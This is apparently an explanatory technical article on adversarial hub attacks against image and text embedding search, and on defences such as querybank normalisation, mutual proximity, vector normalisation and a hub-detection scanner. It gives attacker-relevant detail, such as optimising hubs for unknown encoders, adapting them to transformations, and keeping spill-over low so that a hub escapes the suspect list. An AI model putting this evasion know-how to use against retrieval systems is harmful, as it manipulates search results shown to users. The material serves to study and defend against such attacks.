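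Zhang and colleagues describe the application's encoder as a proprietary variant of CLIP, but the code in Pinecone's tutorial for this kind of application, *image search in typescript*, loads a public copy of CLIP ViT-B/32. If Zhang and colleagues tested the same code, an attacker could have downloaded the encoder and attacked it with full knowledge of the model, probably with better results.

The encoder was evidently not the one used to make the hubs, since OpenCLIP-ViT puts the right species first for 59.5% of the same queries. The test is therefore better evidence than the successes on COCO that hubs transfer between encoders. But its figures are not comparable with those on COCO, because the gallery was much smaller and hubs seldom come first in image-to-image search even when the attacker has the encoder.

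### Captions borrowed from other collections

An attacker who knows the encoder but has no real queries can look for example queries in a demonstration of the system or borrow captions from a public data set. Zhang and colleagues made hubs from captions of short videos (MSR-VTT), sounds (AudioCaps) and birds (CUB-200), then tested them on COCO captions. The table shows how often each kind of hub ranked first.

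| Source of captions | Universal hub | Word-based hub | Cluster-based hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| AudioCaps | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| CUB-200 | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |

The universal hubs were much weaker than those made from COCO's own captions, but even the one made from bird descriptions ranked first for about 1,200 captions, nearly twelve times as many as the strongest natural hub. The MSR-VTT hub ranked in the top ten for 76.8% of captions.

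The geometry shows what makes a good substitute. Let m be the centroid of the real queries and p the centroid of the borrowed ones. A vector that points along p has an average cosine with the real queries of

m·p / |p| ≈ b / √a

where b is the average cosine between a borrowed query and a real one, and a is the average cosine between two borrowed queries. A good substitute set therefore has a high b and a low a: its captions resemble what users type, and they differ from one another. If they are all alike, their centroid contains too much of what is peculiar to them.

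Suppose that b = 0.18 and a = 0.22 for video descriptions, and b = 0.12 and a = 0.50 for bird descriptions (all four figures are invented). The averages are 0.38 and 0.17, compared with a limit of 0.47 for real captions. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute MSR-VTT's good result to its similarity to COCO, and CUB-200's poor result to its narrow subject.

The cluster-based hubs come close to the 100% that Zhang and colleagues achieved with real captions, but the test favours the attacker. They pooled the borrowed captions with COCO's own, divided the pool into 300 clusters, and aimed each hub at the centroid of a cluster's borrowed captions. They then tested it on the COCO captions in the same cluster. An attacker without the real queries could not form these clusters, and the test covers only subjects that appear in both collections. For CUB-200, the standard deviation is zero, perhaps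 because only one cluster contained captions from both collections. The result still shows that an attacker interested in one subject needs no real queries if similar captions are available.

Surprisingly, the word-based hubs from MSR-VTT and AudioCaps did about twice as well as the hubs made from real COCO captions, which scored 28.6%. The two tests used different words, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they add to the suspicion that something other than the captions weakened the original word-based hubs.

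### How easily an attacker can guess the encoder

Zhang and colleagues argue that the need for a similar encoder may not limit attackers much, because most real systems use one of a few encoders. An attacker can guess the likely ones and optimize the hub for all of them. The paper gives no figures for this, and there is little public evidence about deployed systems.

The limited evidence is mostly about which encoders developers are likely to start with. Pinecone's tutorial, an example in Pinecone's documentation and a recipe from Pixeltable, which makes data software, all use OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Shereen and colleagues report 7.2 million downloads of a large CLIP model in the month to 16 October 2025. Download counts include repeat downloads and experiments, and tutorials are weak evidence of what a large shopping site runs. But a small site that copied one of these examples would be open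 to an attacker with full knowledge of its encoder.

Other systems are harder to guess. Some rely on commercial services that don't publish their weights. *Vis-Poison* (2026) describes another common design, in which a model writes a caption for each image and the system compares queries with the captions instead of image embeddings. A hub image would then have to mislead the captioning model.

If the attack requires a model with the same weights as the target, narrowing the target down to a few designs is not enough. The failure on AudioCLIP suggests that an operator might already block simple transfer by training a public encoder further on its own data, though Zhang and colleagues did not test how much training that would take.

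Making one image for many encoders can also make it less effective. When Shereen and colleagues optimised an image on several encoders including the target, it always ranked first with CLIP but never with GME, one of the newer encoders. Images made with full knowledge of the target system ranked first with GME 60–80% of the time. An attacker who can upload several images could avoid this problem by making a separate hub for each public encoder and then searching the site to see which one comes up. That would work against an unmodified public encoder, but the results on RN50 and AudioCLIP give little reason to expect success against a private one.

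## Adjusting similarity scores and filtering images

An operator can defend a gallery by correcting the scores of images that match too many queries, or by altering every image slightly before embedding it. Score correction comes from research on natural hubs. It largely stops universal hubs but has little effect on hubs aimed at one subject.

### What counts as a high score

Hubness corrections estimate how similar each image is to queries in general and lower its scores accordingly. A similarity of 0.39 means little for an image that scores about 0.39 with every query, whereas 0.31 is exceptional for an ordinary photograph, which has an average similarity of only 0.014 to ImageBind's captions.

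The simplest correction subtracts the image's average similarity to a sample of queries. The hub then falls from 0.39 to about 0, while the correct image falls only from 0.31 to about 0.30. If q is the user's query, g the image and m the centroid of the sampled queries, the corrected score is

q·g − m·g = (q − m)·g

The operator can therefore get the same ranking by subtracting m from every query. This removes the direction that all captions share, which a universal hub also points in. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind as very fast but less accurate than corrections that give more weight to the queries an image fits best.

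### Querybank normalisation step by step

Bogolin and colleagues developed the best-known correction of the more accurate type, querybank normalisation. It works as follows:

1. The operator collects a query bank of N typical queries, b_1 to b_N, for example from the captions used in training.
2. The system computes the similarity of every gallery image to every query in the bank. It can do this in advance, since the result doesn't depend on what users type.
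3. Every image that comes first for at least one bank query goes on a list of suspects.
4. When a user's query q arrives, the system ranks the gallery as usual. If the image in first place is not a suspect, the ranking stands.
5. If the image in first place is a suspect, the system rescores the whole gallery and ranks it again.

With s for cosine similarity, the new score of an image g is

exp(β s(q, g)) / [ exp(β s(b_1, g)) + … + exp(β s(b_N, g)) ]

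The number β controls how much the closest bank queries dominate the total, and Bogolin and colleagues found that 20 worked best. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, show that the formula ranks images in the same order as

s(q, g) − (1/β) × log[ exp(β s(b_1, g)) + … + exp(β s(b_N, g)) ]

This is again a similarity minus a deduction, and the deduction is a single number that the system can store with each image.

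In the example below, a user searches for "a red bus at a stop". The hub scores 0.39 and the correct photograph scores 0.31. The bank holds four queries, whose scores are invented.

| Query | Hub: s | Hub: exp(20s) | Bus photograph: s | Bus photograph: exp(20s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: "a birthday cake" | 0.40 | 2,981 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Bank: "a man on a surfboard" | 0.38 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
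| Bank: "a dog asleep on a sofa" | 0.39 | 2,441 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| Bank: "a bus in heavy traffic" | 0.38 | 1,998 | 0.25 | 148.4 |
| Total for the bank | | 9,418 | | 152 |
| User: "a red bus at a stop" | 0.39 | 2,441 | 0.31 | 493 |
| **New score** | | **0.26** | | **3.2** |

The hub ranks first for the birthday cake query, so the system treats it as suspect and rescores the gallery. The photograph now scores 3.2 and the hub 0.26. Nearly all of the photograph's total comes from one bank query about a bus, and without that query its new score would be 133 instead of 3.2.

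The bank doesn't have to contain the queries that users will type. On a collection of videos, a bank of 60,000 training captions raised the share of searches that ranked the correct video first from 14.9% to 17.3%. A bank made of the test queries raised it to 17.5%. Bogolin and colleagues also got good results with a few thousand captions.

They introduced the list of suspects because a badly matched bank can do harm. When they filled the bank with descriptions of film scenes and rescored the gallery for every query, the share fell to 11.6%. With the list of suspects, it stayed at 14.9%.

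### Related corrections

Comparing every image with every bank query is slow, so Chowdhury and colleagues use only the k bank queries closest to each image. They average the image's similarities to these k queries, multiply the average by a constant α and subtract the result from the image's scores. Using a search index to find the k queries is more than 100 times faster than exhaustive comparison and lowers accuracy by at most 0.2%. With CLIP on COCO, the correction reduced the largest natural hub from 162 captions to 48.

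The shortcut penalizes a deliberate hub less. In the example above, with k = 1 and α = 0.75, the hub would score 0.39 − 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.09 and the bus photograph 0.31 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.12, so the photograph would still rank higher, but only by 0.03. If the bank held a query that fitted the photograph as well as the user's does, the photograph would score 0.08 and rank below the hub. A universal hub is unusual because it is fairly close to all queries, which is hard to detect from its few closest queries.

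In *Balance Act*, Wang, Jian and Xue (2023) add a second bank, made of items of the same kind as the gallery. They compute a score from each bank and multiply the two. They reason that a hub lies close to items of both kinds. That may be true of natural hubs, but the ImageBind figures suggest that the second bank doesn't help much against a deliberate one. A hub 30 degrees from the captions' centroid can have an average similarity to other images of at most about 0.30, and ordinary images average 0.292. The second bank would therefore penalise the hub hardly more than any other image.

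Pan and colleagues also use two banks, but they adjust the table of similarities until every query has the same total and every item has the same total. They then use the adjusted table to set each item's deduction.

Lin and colleagues object that all such corrections depend on knowing roughly what users will ask. Their method, NeighborRetr, reduces hubness during the encoder's training. It discounts an item's similarity to a query by the item's average similarity to items in the other modality, then uses the adjusted score to pull relevant images closer to the query and push irrelevant hubs away. Another term in the loss favours retrieving all items equally often. An attacker with the trained encoder could still compute a centroid and make an image whose embedding is close to it, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether their training makes this harder.

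### Tests against deliberate hubs

Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation on COCO with ImageBind. They recomputed the suspects and totals after adding each hub, which is the best case for the defender.

| Hub | Tested on | Hub first, without → with correction | Hub in top 10, without → with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All captions | 85.1% → 0.0% | 99.0% → 12.2% |
| Word-based | Captions with the word | 28.6% → 22.9% | 61.7% → 53.6% |
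| Word-based | Unrelated captions | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.7% → 0.3% |
| Cluster-based | Captions in the cluster | 100% → 95.3% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Cluster-based | Unrelated captions | 8.6% → 0.1% | 18.4% → 7.6% |

With the correction, the universal hub never ranks first, and its median rank drops from 1 to 700. The correct image comes first for 49.7% of captions, compared with 10.9% without the correction. This is slightly better than the 48.4% for an untouched gallery with no correction, because the method also demotes natural hubs.

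The hub probably remains in the top ten for 12.2% of captions because the system keeps the original ranking when the first image is not on the list of suspects. Before the correction, another image was first and the hub was in places 2 to 10 for 99.0 − 85.1 = 13.9% of captions. The top-five figures fit this explanation, since the hub was in places 2 to 5 for 13.0% of captions before the correction and in the top five for 11.5% after it.

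If this explanation is right, an operator could remove most of the remaining appearances by rescoring the gallery for every query. That would be risky with a poorly matched bank, as the test with film descriptions showed. With a well-matched bank, Bogolin and colleagues found that rescoring every query worked as well as rescoring only for suspects (17.1% and 17.0% on the video collection). A site that can fill its bank from its own search logs would lose little by rescoring every query.

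With the faster correction from Chowdhury and colleagues, the universal hub still ranked first for 3.3% of captions and in the top ten for 45.2%. The 3.3% is about 825 captions, eight times as many as for the strongest natural hub without any correction. Zhang and colleagues expect that a hub designed with this correction in mind would do even better, but they did not test this.

### Why hubs for one subject survive

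The correction lowers a hub's score only to the extent that the hub is close to many queries in the bank. A bank of general queries contains few on any one subject, so the correction only slightly lowers the score of a hub aimed at a single subject.

A rough calculation of the effect uses the invented cluster-based hub from the earlier estimate, which has a similarity of 0.62 to captions in its cluster and 0.26 to all others. It assumes that the bank holds 1,000 queries, one of which belongs to the cluster, and that the correct image scores 0.31 for one bank query and 0.014 for the rest. The table gives the scores after the deduction, leaving out a constant that is the same for all images.

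| Image | Raw score | Deduction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, for a query in its cluster | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Hub, for an unrelated query | 0.26 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Correct image | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The hub still wins within its subject and loses everywhere else, as the cluster-based hubs did in the experiment.

Enlarging a general bank would not change this result, because the deduction depends on the share of bank queries that concern the subject. If that share were a tenth, the hub's corrected score would fall to 0.12. The correct image's score would fall to 0.17, assuming it scores 0.25 for the other queries on the subject, so it would rank above the hub. But no bank can have a tenth of its queries on each of a thousand subjects. A higher β would give more weight to the one related query, but it would make ordinary searches less accurate if 20 is the best value for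 them.

An operator who knows which subjects attract advertisers could add queries on those subjects to the bank. The faster correction might also work better against hubs aimed at one subject than against universal hubs, because it uses only the closest queries, but it would need several bank queries on that subject. Zhang and colleagues report its results only for universal hubs.

The correction also makes cluster-based hubs harder to notice, because it removes most of the appearances for unrelated captions that might have given them away. It cut the number of unrelated captions for which such a hub came first from about 2,150 to about 25, while the hub still came first for nearly all of its 25 target captions. The total of roughly 50 is half that of the strongest natural hub in an uncorrected gallery.

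A hub with less spill-over could escape the correction entirely. If it never ranked first for a bank query, it would not be on the list of suspected hubs, and the system would keep the original ranking whenever it ranked first for a user's query.

### The cost of updating and the delay for new images

The stored totals and the list of suspects describe the gallery as it was when the system last computed them. Zhang and colleagues call a defence diligent if it recomputes them whenever the gallery changes, and lazy if it does so only occasionally. Under a lazy defence, a newly uploaded hub is not yet a suspect, so the system returns the uncorrected ranking whenever the hub comes first. If the operator updates nightly, a new hub can go unchecked for up to a day, and the attacker can upload another the next morning.

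Zhang and colleagues argue that the diligent defence takes too much computation for real systems, because a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries and the system would have to recompute everything for each new image. This seems too pessimistic for uploads, because a new image doesn't change the totals of the others. The system only has to compare the new image with the bank, and can tell whether it is a suspect by checking its scores against the best score so far for each bank query. With a million bank queries and embeddings of 512 numbers, this takes about half a billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second. The operator could keep each new image out of the search results until it has been checked.

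Deleting an image takes slightly more work, because the operator must find a new top-ranked image for each bank query where the deleted image ranked first. The operator needs to recompute everything only when changing the encoder or the bank.

Bank size matters less against universal hubs than Zhang and colleagues suggest. An attacker needs only about 100 captions to locate the centroid, and for the same reason a defender needs only a modest sample to detect that an image is close to captions in general. A very large bank helps mainly against hubs that target one subject.

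### Mutual proximity in a music recommender

*Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* tests a correction called mutual proximity on the Austrian music platform described earlier. If d is the distance between two songs and n the number of songs, the mutual proximity of songs x and t is

(number of songs j with d(x, j) > d(x, t) and d(t, j) > d(t, x)) / n

The value is high only if each song is among the other's closest neighbours. A hub may be the nearest song to x, but if hundreds of other songs are closer to the hub than x is, those songs all fail the second condition. The hub then gets a lower value than a song that has x among its closest neighbours, so it can drop down the list of recommendations for x.

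The test used 5,000 songs, and an altered song again counted as a hub if it appeared in at least 25 lists. Hoedt and colleagues also adapted the attack to the defence, which Zhang and colleagues did not do for querybank normalisation. The last column gives the loudness of the song relative to the added noise. The noise is hardly audible when this ratio is above 40 decibels and becomes disruptive below 20.

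| Attack | Defence | Songs turned into hubs | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 44.1% | 39.0 dB |
| Original, continued until the song is a hub despite the defence | Mutual proximity | 2.5% | 28.3 dB |
| Aimed at mutual proximity itself | Mutual proximity | 0.4% | 42.9 dB |
| The same, with no penalty for noise | Mutual proximity | 5.7% | 20.4 dB |

Applying the correction after an attack on the undefended system turned 2,193 of the 2,206 new hubs back into normal songs. The correction also improved the recommender when there was no attack. The number of songs that never appeared in any list fell from 1,663 to 408, and a measure of retrieval accuracy rose from 43.7% to 47.7%.

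These results are encouraging because they hold up against an attacker who knows the defence, but the original attack was much weaker than the one on image search. It imitated existing hubs, and a song needed to reach only 0.5% of the lists to count as a success. The study does not test songs aimed at the listeners of one genre, the equivalent of a concept-specific hub. In text-to-image search, the method would also need a bank of queries to measure how close the image is to other queries.

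### Corrections for text databases

Li and colleagues tested three corrections against their attack, which plants vectors at cluster centres. All three change the stored vectors. Z-score normalisation rescales the numbers within each vector so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Centred L2 normalisation subtracts the average vector from every vector and scales the results to length one. The third, noHub, replaces the vectors with new ones spread evenly over a sphere, while trying to keep neighbours together.

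| Correction | Planted share of top 10: HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | Recall in top 10: HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 54.9% | 52.9% | | | |
| Z-score | 83.1% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 85.8% | 89.7% | 87.5% |
| Centred L2 | 1.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 58.7% | 76.7% | 66.8% |
| noHub | 0.7% | 13.9% | 47.3% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 10.4% |

Z-score normalisation kept most of the search quality but made the attack stronger on all three collections. NoHub severely reduced search quality and failed to stop the attack on Natural Questions. Centred L2 normalisation was the best compromise, though it lost 23% to 41% of the relevant results.

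The loss of recall may overstate the harm. Li and colleagues treat the results of exact search as the true nearest neighbours, so their recall probably measures agreement with the uncorrected ranking. In that case, recall would fall even if a correction replaced a bad result with a better one. Querybank normalisation, by contrast, made correct images rank first more often. The two tests also differ in what they search and in the number of planted items, so they don't show which correction would work best against a single hub image.

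### Altering images before embedding them

A hub image depends on a precise pattern of small pixel changes, and an operator can try to disrupt it before the encoder processes the image. Zhang and colleagues considered six common transformations: JPEG compression, blurring, random shifts and rotations, colour changes, mirroring and perspective changes. Unlike score correction, this defence needs no query bank, and the operator applies it only once to each upload.

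The transformations also remove or distort details that the encoder uses to match a photograph to its caption. On COCO, they lowered R@1 for correct images by an average of 14.1% across the encoders. Mild compression alone would presumably lower R@1 less, but it would also disturb the hub less.

An attacker can prepare for the defence by applying the same transformations while computing the hub. The search then favours pixel changes that still work after the image has been blurred or rotated. Hubs made this way ranked first for 24.6% of captions with ImageBind. This is far below 85.1%, so the defence weakens the attack, but it is still about 6,150 captions, 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub. Zhang and colleagues used a simple adaptation and did not study how much further an attacker could go.

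### Training the encoder to resist attacks

Adversarial training puts altered images into the training data so that the encoder learns to embed them correctly. The developer has to compute new attacks as the encoder changes. Each step of an attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so even ten steps per image would multiply the computation needed for training by roughly eleven. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly demonstrated robustness to attacks on small data sets of tiny pictures, while search systems use large encoders and detailed photographs.

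It is also unclear which small changes the encoder should learn to ignore. A classifier should still label a slightly altered picture of a dog as a dog, but a search encoder has to tell apart photographs that differ only in small details, and attackers exploit that sensitivity. For every subject that users might search for, the developer would have to specify which changes should move an embedding.

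## Detecting hubs by counting how often items are returned

An operator can also find and delete the hub without changing the similarity scores. The obvious way to find it is to run many queries, count how often each item is returned and inspect the items with the highest counts. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* describes a free scanner that does this and runs several other tests. Four of the paper's five authors work at Cisco, which distributes the scanner. In Cisco's announcement, Chang, Habler and Narajala write that the research also underlies part of the company's commercial security product, AI Defense.

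The scanner is mainly meant to protect document stores, but it works on any embeddings, so it can scan an image gallery. Two of the paper's three main test collections consist of images.

### Choosing the probe queries

A scan needs probe queries that resemble what users will search for. The scanner can group the stored items with k-means and use the cluster centroids as queries, so that every region of the gallery gets some probes. It can also use the embeddings of randomly chosen items, which puts more probes where there are more items. If the operator has a record of real searches, the scanner can add those.

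In the paper's experiments, the scanner ran 10,000 probes, half of them random items and half centroids, which is an odd mix for a gallery of 5,010 images. If the random items were drawn without repeats, they would include nearly the whole gallery. Dividing the gallery into 5,000 clusters would leave about one image in each, so most centroids would also be gallery images. The scan would then come close to searching the gallery for its own images. In a text-to-image system, it would also use images as probes where users type captions, and this mismatch can hide a hub.

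### Counting the hits

For each probe, the scanner retrieves the top k items and credits each of them with a hit. The hits don't all count equally. An item at rank r and distance d from the probe receives

w = w_rank(r) × w_dist(d)

so a hit counts for more if the item is near the top of the list or very close to the probe. The paper does not specify the two functions. If w_rank were 1/r and w_dist were always 1, for example, one first place would count as much as twenty twentieth places. The weighting makes sense because an item that keeps taking the best places does more harm than one that keeps just making the list. Dividing an item's total by the number of probes gives a weighted hub rate.

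### The robust z-score

The scanner converts each rate into a robust z-score, which measures how far the rate lies above the median in units of the typical spread. The paper gives no formula. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, use the standard one for a similar purpose, with a safeguard for very small spreads. Without the safeguard it is

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

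where x is the item's rate or count. MAD is the median absolute deviation. To compute it, subtract the median from every item's count, ignore the signs, and take the median of the results. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

With k = 20, 10,000 probes fill 200,000 places, so 5,010 images get an average of about 40 hits each. Suppose that all hits count equally, that the median is 30 and that the MAD is 12. Both numbers are invented, with the median below the average because hit counts are skewed. The denominator is then 17.8, and an image with 4,000 hits has a score of

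z = (4,000 − 30) / 17.8 = 223

An image with 40 hits scores 0.6. The paper treats images that score above 5 as potential threats. In this example, that means more than 119 hits, about three times the average.

An ordinary z-score uses the mean and the standard deviation, and hubs inflate both. If a fraction p of the items are hubs with one high count and all other items share one low count, the ordinary z-score of a hub is

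√( (1 − p) / p )

however high its count. For ten hubs among 5,010 items this is 22, which is still conspicuous. If hubs make up 5% of the items, it is only 4.4, and none of them reaches the threshold of 5. The median and the MAD would barely change in either case.

The paper adds that a score of 6 would occur about once in 500 million cases in a normal distribution. That figure doesn't apply to hit counts, because natural hubs give them a long upper tail.

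### Spread over query clusters

The scanner's entropy test, described earlier, measures how evenly an item's hits are spread over clusters of probes. If p_1 to p_C are the shares of the hits that come from each of C clusters, the normalised entropy is

−( p_1 log p_1 + … + p_C log p_C ) / log C

where a cluster without hits contributes nothing. The table shows three invented images and four clusters.

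| Image | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1,600 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 | 0.92 |
| Surfer | 38 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Foggy street | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The foggy street has only a hundredth of the hub's hits but scores higher, because the measure ignores the number of hits. The measure is therefore useful only together with the count. The invented hub's score happens to match the 0.92 of the paper's universal hubs. The paper's concept-specific hubs scored 0.06, which wrongly suggests that they are not hubs.

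### Stability under noise

The stability test takes the 200 items with the highest hubness scores, adds random noise to the probe embeddings and searches again. An item that keeps its hits gets a stability score near 1. The reasoning is that a hub in the middle of the queries stays close to them when they shift slightly, while an ordinary item stops being returned as its queries shift toward other subjects.

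It is unclear how much the noise changes the queries. Its standard deviation is 0.15. If this applies to each of the 512 numbers in a CLIP embedding, as the formula implies, the noise is 3.4 times as long as the query, and the new query has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with the original, which would leave little of the original meaning. If 0.15 is the length of the whole noise vector, the cosine similarity is 0.99 and the meaning would hardly change.

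To validate the stability test, the paper compares two kinds of planted hub. Under noise, hit counts changed by less than 4% for hubs optimised on queries and by up to 68% for hubs made as weighted averages of varied documents, which the paper calls brittle. The paper concludes that the test catches the brittle hubs, but the score rises with stability and has a positive weight in the final sum, so brittle hubs receive fewer points than stable ones and move down the list. Catching them would require a score that increases with the size of the change. The experiment shows that the two kinds of hub behave differently, but the paper gives no recall for the brittle ones.

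### Cross-modal hits, subjects and duplicates

In a store that mixes texts and images, the scanner also keeps a separate count of cross-modal hits, where the probe and the item are of different kinds, and computes a robust z-score for these counts too. This adds nothing in a gallery that contains only images. The new score repeats the old one if all probes are texts, since every hit is then cross-modal, and there are no cross-modal hits to count if all probes are images. The paper reports no experiment on this test.

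A further test is designed to detect hubs aimed at one subject. It computes a robust z-score within each subject and a Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally an item's hits are distributed across subjects. An item whose hits all come from one of 40 subjects has a coefficient of 0.975. Unlike the entropy test, which raises an item's score when its hits are scattered, this test raises the score when they are concentrated.

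The scanner also looks for groups of near-identical items, because an attacker may upload several copies of a hub. It reduces the scores of large groups because they are often harmless boilerplate. This could also lower the scores of adversarial hubs, since hubs aimed at the same centroid are near-duplicates. The centroids of two separate samples of 200 ImageBind captions have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

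### The final score and the verdict

The scanner adds up the results with these default weights:

| Test | Weight |
|---|---|
| Robust z-score of the hub rate | 1.0 |
| Hits concentrated on one subject | 0.5 |
| Cross-modal hits | 0.5 |
| Spread over query clusters | 0.3 |
| Stability | 0.2 |

The operator can first rescale each result to lie between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, the entropy test adds at most 0.3 points to a z-score that may be 20 or 200, so it can only break near-ties.

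Items at or above the 99th percentile of the final score get the verdict "high risk", and those between the 98th and the 99th get "medium risk". These thresholds flag a fixed share of any gallery, whether or not it has been attacked. A gallery of 5,010 images always has about 50 high-risk items and another 50 medium-risk ones, and a gallery of a million items has 10,000 of each. The verdict therefore ranks items for inspection but is not evidence of an attack.

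### Ten planted hubs among 5,000 items

The main experiment planted universal hubs in three collections: Food-101 (photographs of food), COCO, and FiQA (texts about finance). The scanner ranked all items, and the test counted the hubs within an alert budget, the fraction of the gallery a defender is prepared to inspect by hand. Precision is the share of inspected items that are hubs.

| Collection | Hubs planted | Alert budget | Items inspected | Recall | Precision |
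|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Food-101 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| COCO | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| COCO | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| FiQA | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 100% | 100% |

A reviewer who looks at 20 of the 5,000 images finds all ten hubs. The precision is 50%, the highest possible when 20 images are reviewed and only ten hubs exist. However, with so few hubs, missing one would lower recall by ten percentage points.

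The paper also measured the entropy test's contribution on Food-101. With the hub rate alone, four of the first five items and eight of the first ten were hubs. Adding the entropy test raised these counts to five and ten. The gain is only one or two hubs, but it is in the expected direction.

Several of the paper's figures contradict one another. The paper reports 100% recall for Food-101 and COCO at a budget of 0.1%, but that budget covers only five of about 5,000 items, so recall of the ten hubs cannot exceed 50%. The Food-101 test of the separate components does report 50%. The paper also says that all the hubs ranked above the 99.8th percentile, which would put them in the top ten, yet one hub in each image collection ranked lower. On Food-101, the hub rate and entropy together found all ten hubs at a budget of 0.2%, while the full scanner found nine. Either the scanner's other tests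 lowered one hub's rank, or the two runs differed in some way that the paper does not mention.

The reported scores are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives the planted hubs z-scores above 20 and says normal items cluster near zero. But if ranking by hub rate alone put only eight hubs in the top ten, at least two harmless photographs outscored some of the hubs. Adding the entropy test could then move the other two hubs into the top ten only if the harmless photographs were barely ahead or the scanner had rescaled its results.

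### When hubs make up a larger share

Another experiment varied the share of hubs in five collections and ranked items using only the z-score of the hub rate. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen hub ranks above a randomly chosen harmless item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Share of hubs | Food-101 | COCO | FiQA | CodeSearchNet (program code) | PubMed (medical abstracts) |
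|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The hubs' effect on the baseline can't explain the decline in AUC, although the paper attributes the decline to it. The AUC depends only on the order of the items. The z-score subtracts the same median from every item's hub rate and divides by the same MAD, so the order by z-score is the same as the order by hub rate.

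Competition among the hubs is a more likely cause. Each probe has only 20 places to fill, so 500 hubs among 5,000 items can average at most 400 hits each from the 200,000 places, and 1,500 hubs at most 133. Some hubs will get far fewer and look like ordinary items. However, planting that many hubs causes a sudden rise in uploads, which is easy to notice.

Even with a reported AUC of 1.00, some harmless items may rank above a hub, because the value could be rounded up from 0.995. At 0.995, an average of 25 harmless items in a gallery of 5,000 would rank above a hub. In a gallery of a million, the average would be 5,000.

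### Vectors in place of images

The paper describes an attacker who alters an existing item, such as an image, but the hubs it planted were freely optimised vectors. Zhang and colleagues, whose method the paper follows, instead changed the pixels of real images. The search for a universal hub maximised total similarity to 200 target queries, so the planted hubs should lie almost exactly on the centroid of those queries. The real image hub on ImageBind reached a cosine of only 0.86 with the centroid of its own target queries. This difference probably matters little for detecting universal hubs, because the image hub was in the top ten for 99% of captions and would get about 9,900 hits from 10,000 caption probes.

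The choice of probes is harder to explain. In the ImageBind figures, a vector at the centroid of the captions has an average cosine of 0.03 with images, while two images average 0.292 with each other, so image probes would almost never return it. Since the scanner found the hubs in COCO, either the hubs targeted image queries or the probes included captions after all.

Pathak and Sharma independently tested the scanner on 100,000 texts with 24 universal hubs of their own, and it found all of them at a budget of 0.4%. These hubs were again free vectors. Pathak and Sharma also wrote real text for some single-topic hubs, which reached about 86% of the best possible vector's cosine. Their own counting test found every free vector at its main setting, but an average of only 91% of the hubs made of text. Hubs that an attacker could actually upload may therefore be somewhat harder to find.

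### A million items and a median of zero

The paper also reports a test of the scanner without an attack, using the same configuration on a million passages from MS MARCO. If that again meant 10,000 probes and k = 20, there would have been 200,000 hits, an average of 0.2 per passage. At least 800,000 passages would have had no hits, so the median count would have been zero. The MAD would also have been zero, because the deviations from a median of zero are the counts themselves, and the z-score formula would have divided by zero.

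*Adversarial Hubness Detector* gives no rule for this case, although it reports scores for the audit. Pathak and Sharma avoid dividing by zero by keeping the denominator at or above the rate that corresponds to one hit. When the median and the MAD are zero, the z-score therefore equals the number of hits. With 5,571 probes, their typical natural hub came up for 0.11% of them, or about six, and had a z-score of 6.0. At the 99th percentile of natural hubs, the rate was 0.29%, or about 16 probes, and the z-score was 16.0. A threshold of 5 then means more than five hits rather than five standard deviations.

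More probes would also help. The median rises above zero only if more than half a million passages get at least one hit, which takes more than 25,000 probes even if no passage is returned twice. Matching the small gallery's 40 hits per item would take two million probes.

### What the audit of clean passages found

The 99th percentile of the clean passages' final scores was 2.3 and the 99.9th was 5.0, and none of the highest-ranked passages reached 10. The planted hubs from the earlier experiments had scored between 13 and 17, so the paper recommends investigating any passage that scores above 10.

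These hubs came from galleries of about 5,000 items, and nobody planted any among the million passages. A z-score depends on the spread of counts in its own gallery, so scores from the two settings are not on the same scale. If the denominator were one hit, a hub returned for 500 of the 10,000 probes would score about 500. The audit shows that harmless passages rarely get high scores, but how a hub would score in such a collection remains unknown.

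The numbers do not fit the scoring rule either. If every result is rescaled to between 0 and 1, the highest possible score is 2.5, the sum of the weights, so no item could score 5.0 or 13. Without rescaling, hubs with z-scores above 20 should have final scores above 20.

The audit also shows how the reviewer's work grows with the gallery. The table assumes that all hubs fall within the budget.

| Budget, one million items | Items to read | Harmless items per hub, if there are ten hubs | Harmless items, if there is one hub |
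|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 999 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 199 | 1,999 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 399 | 3,999 |

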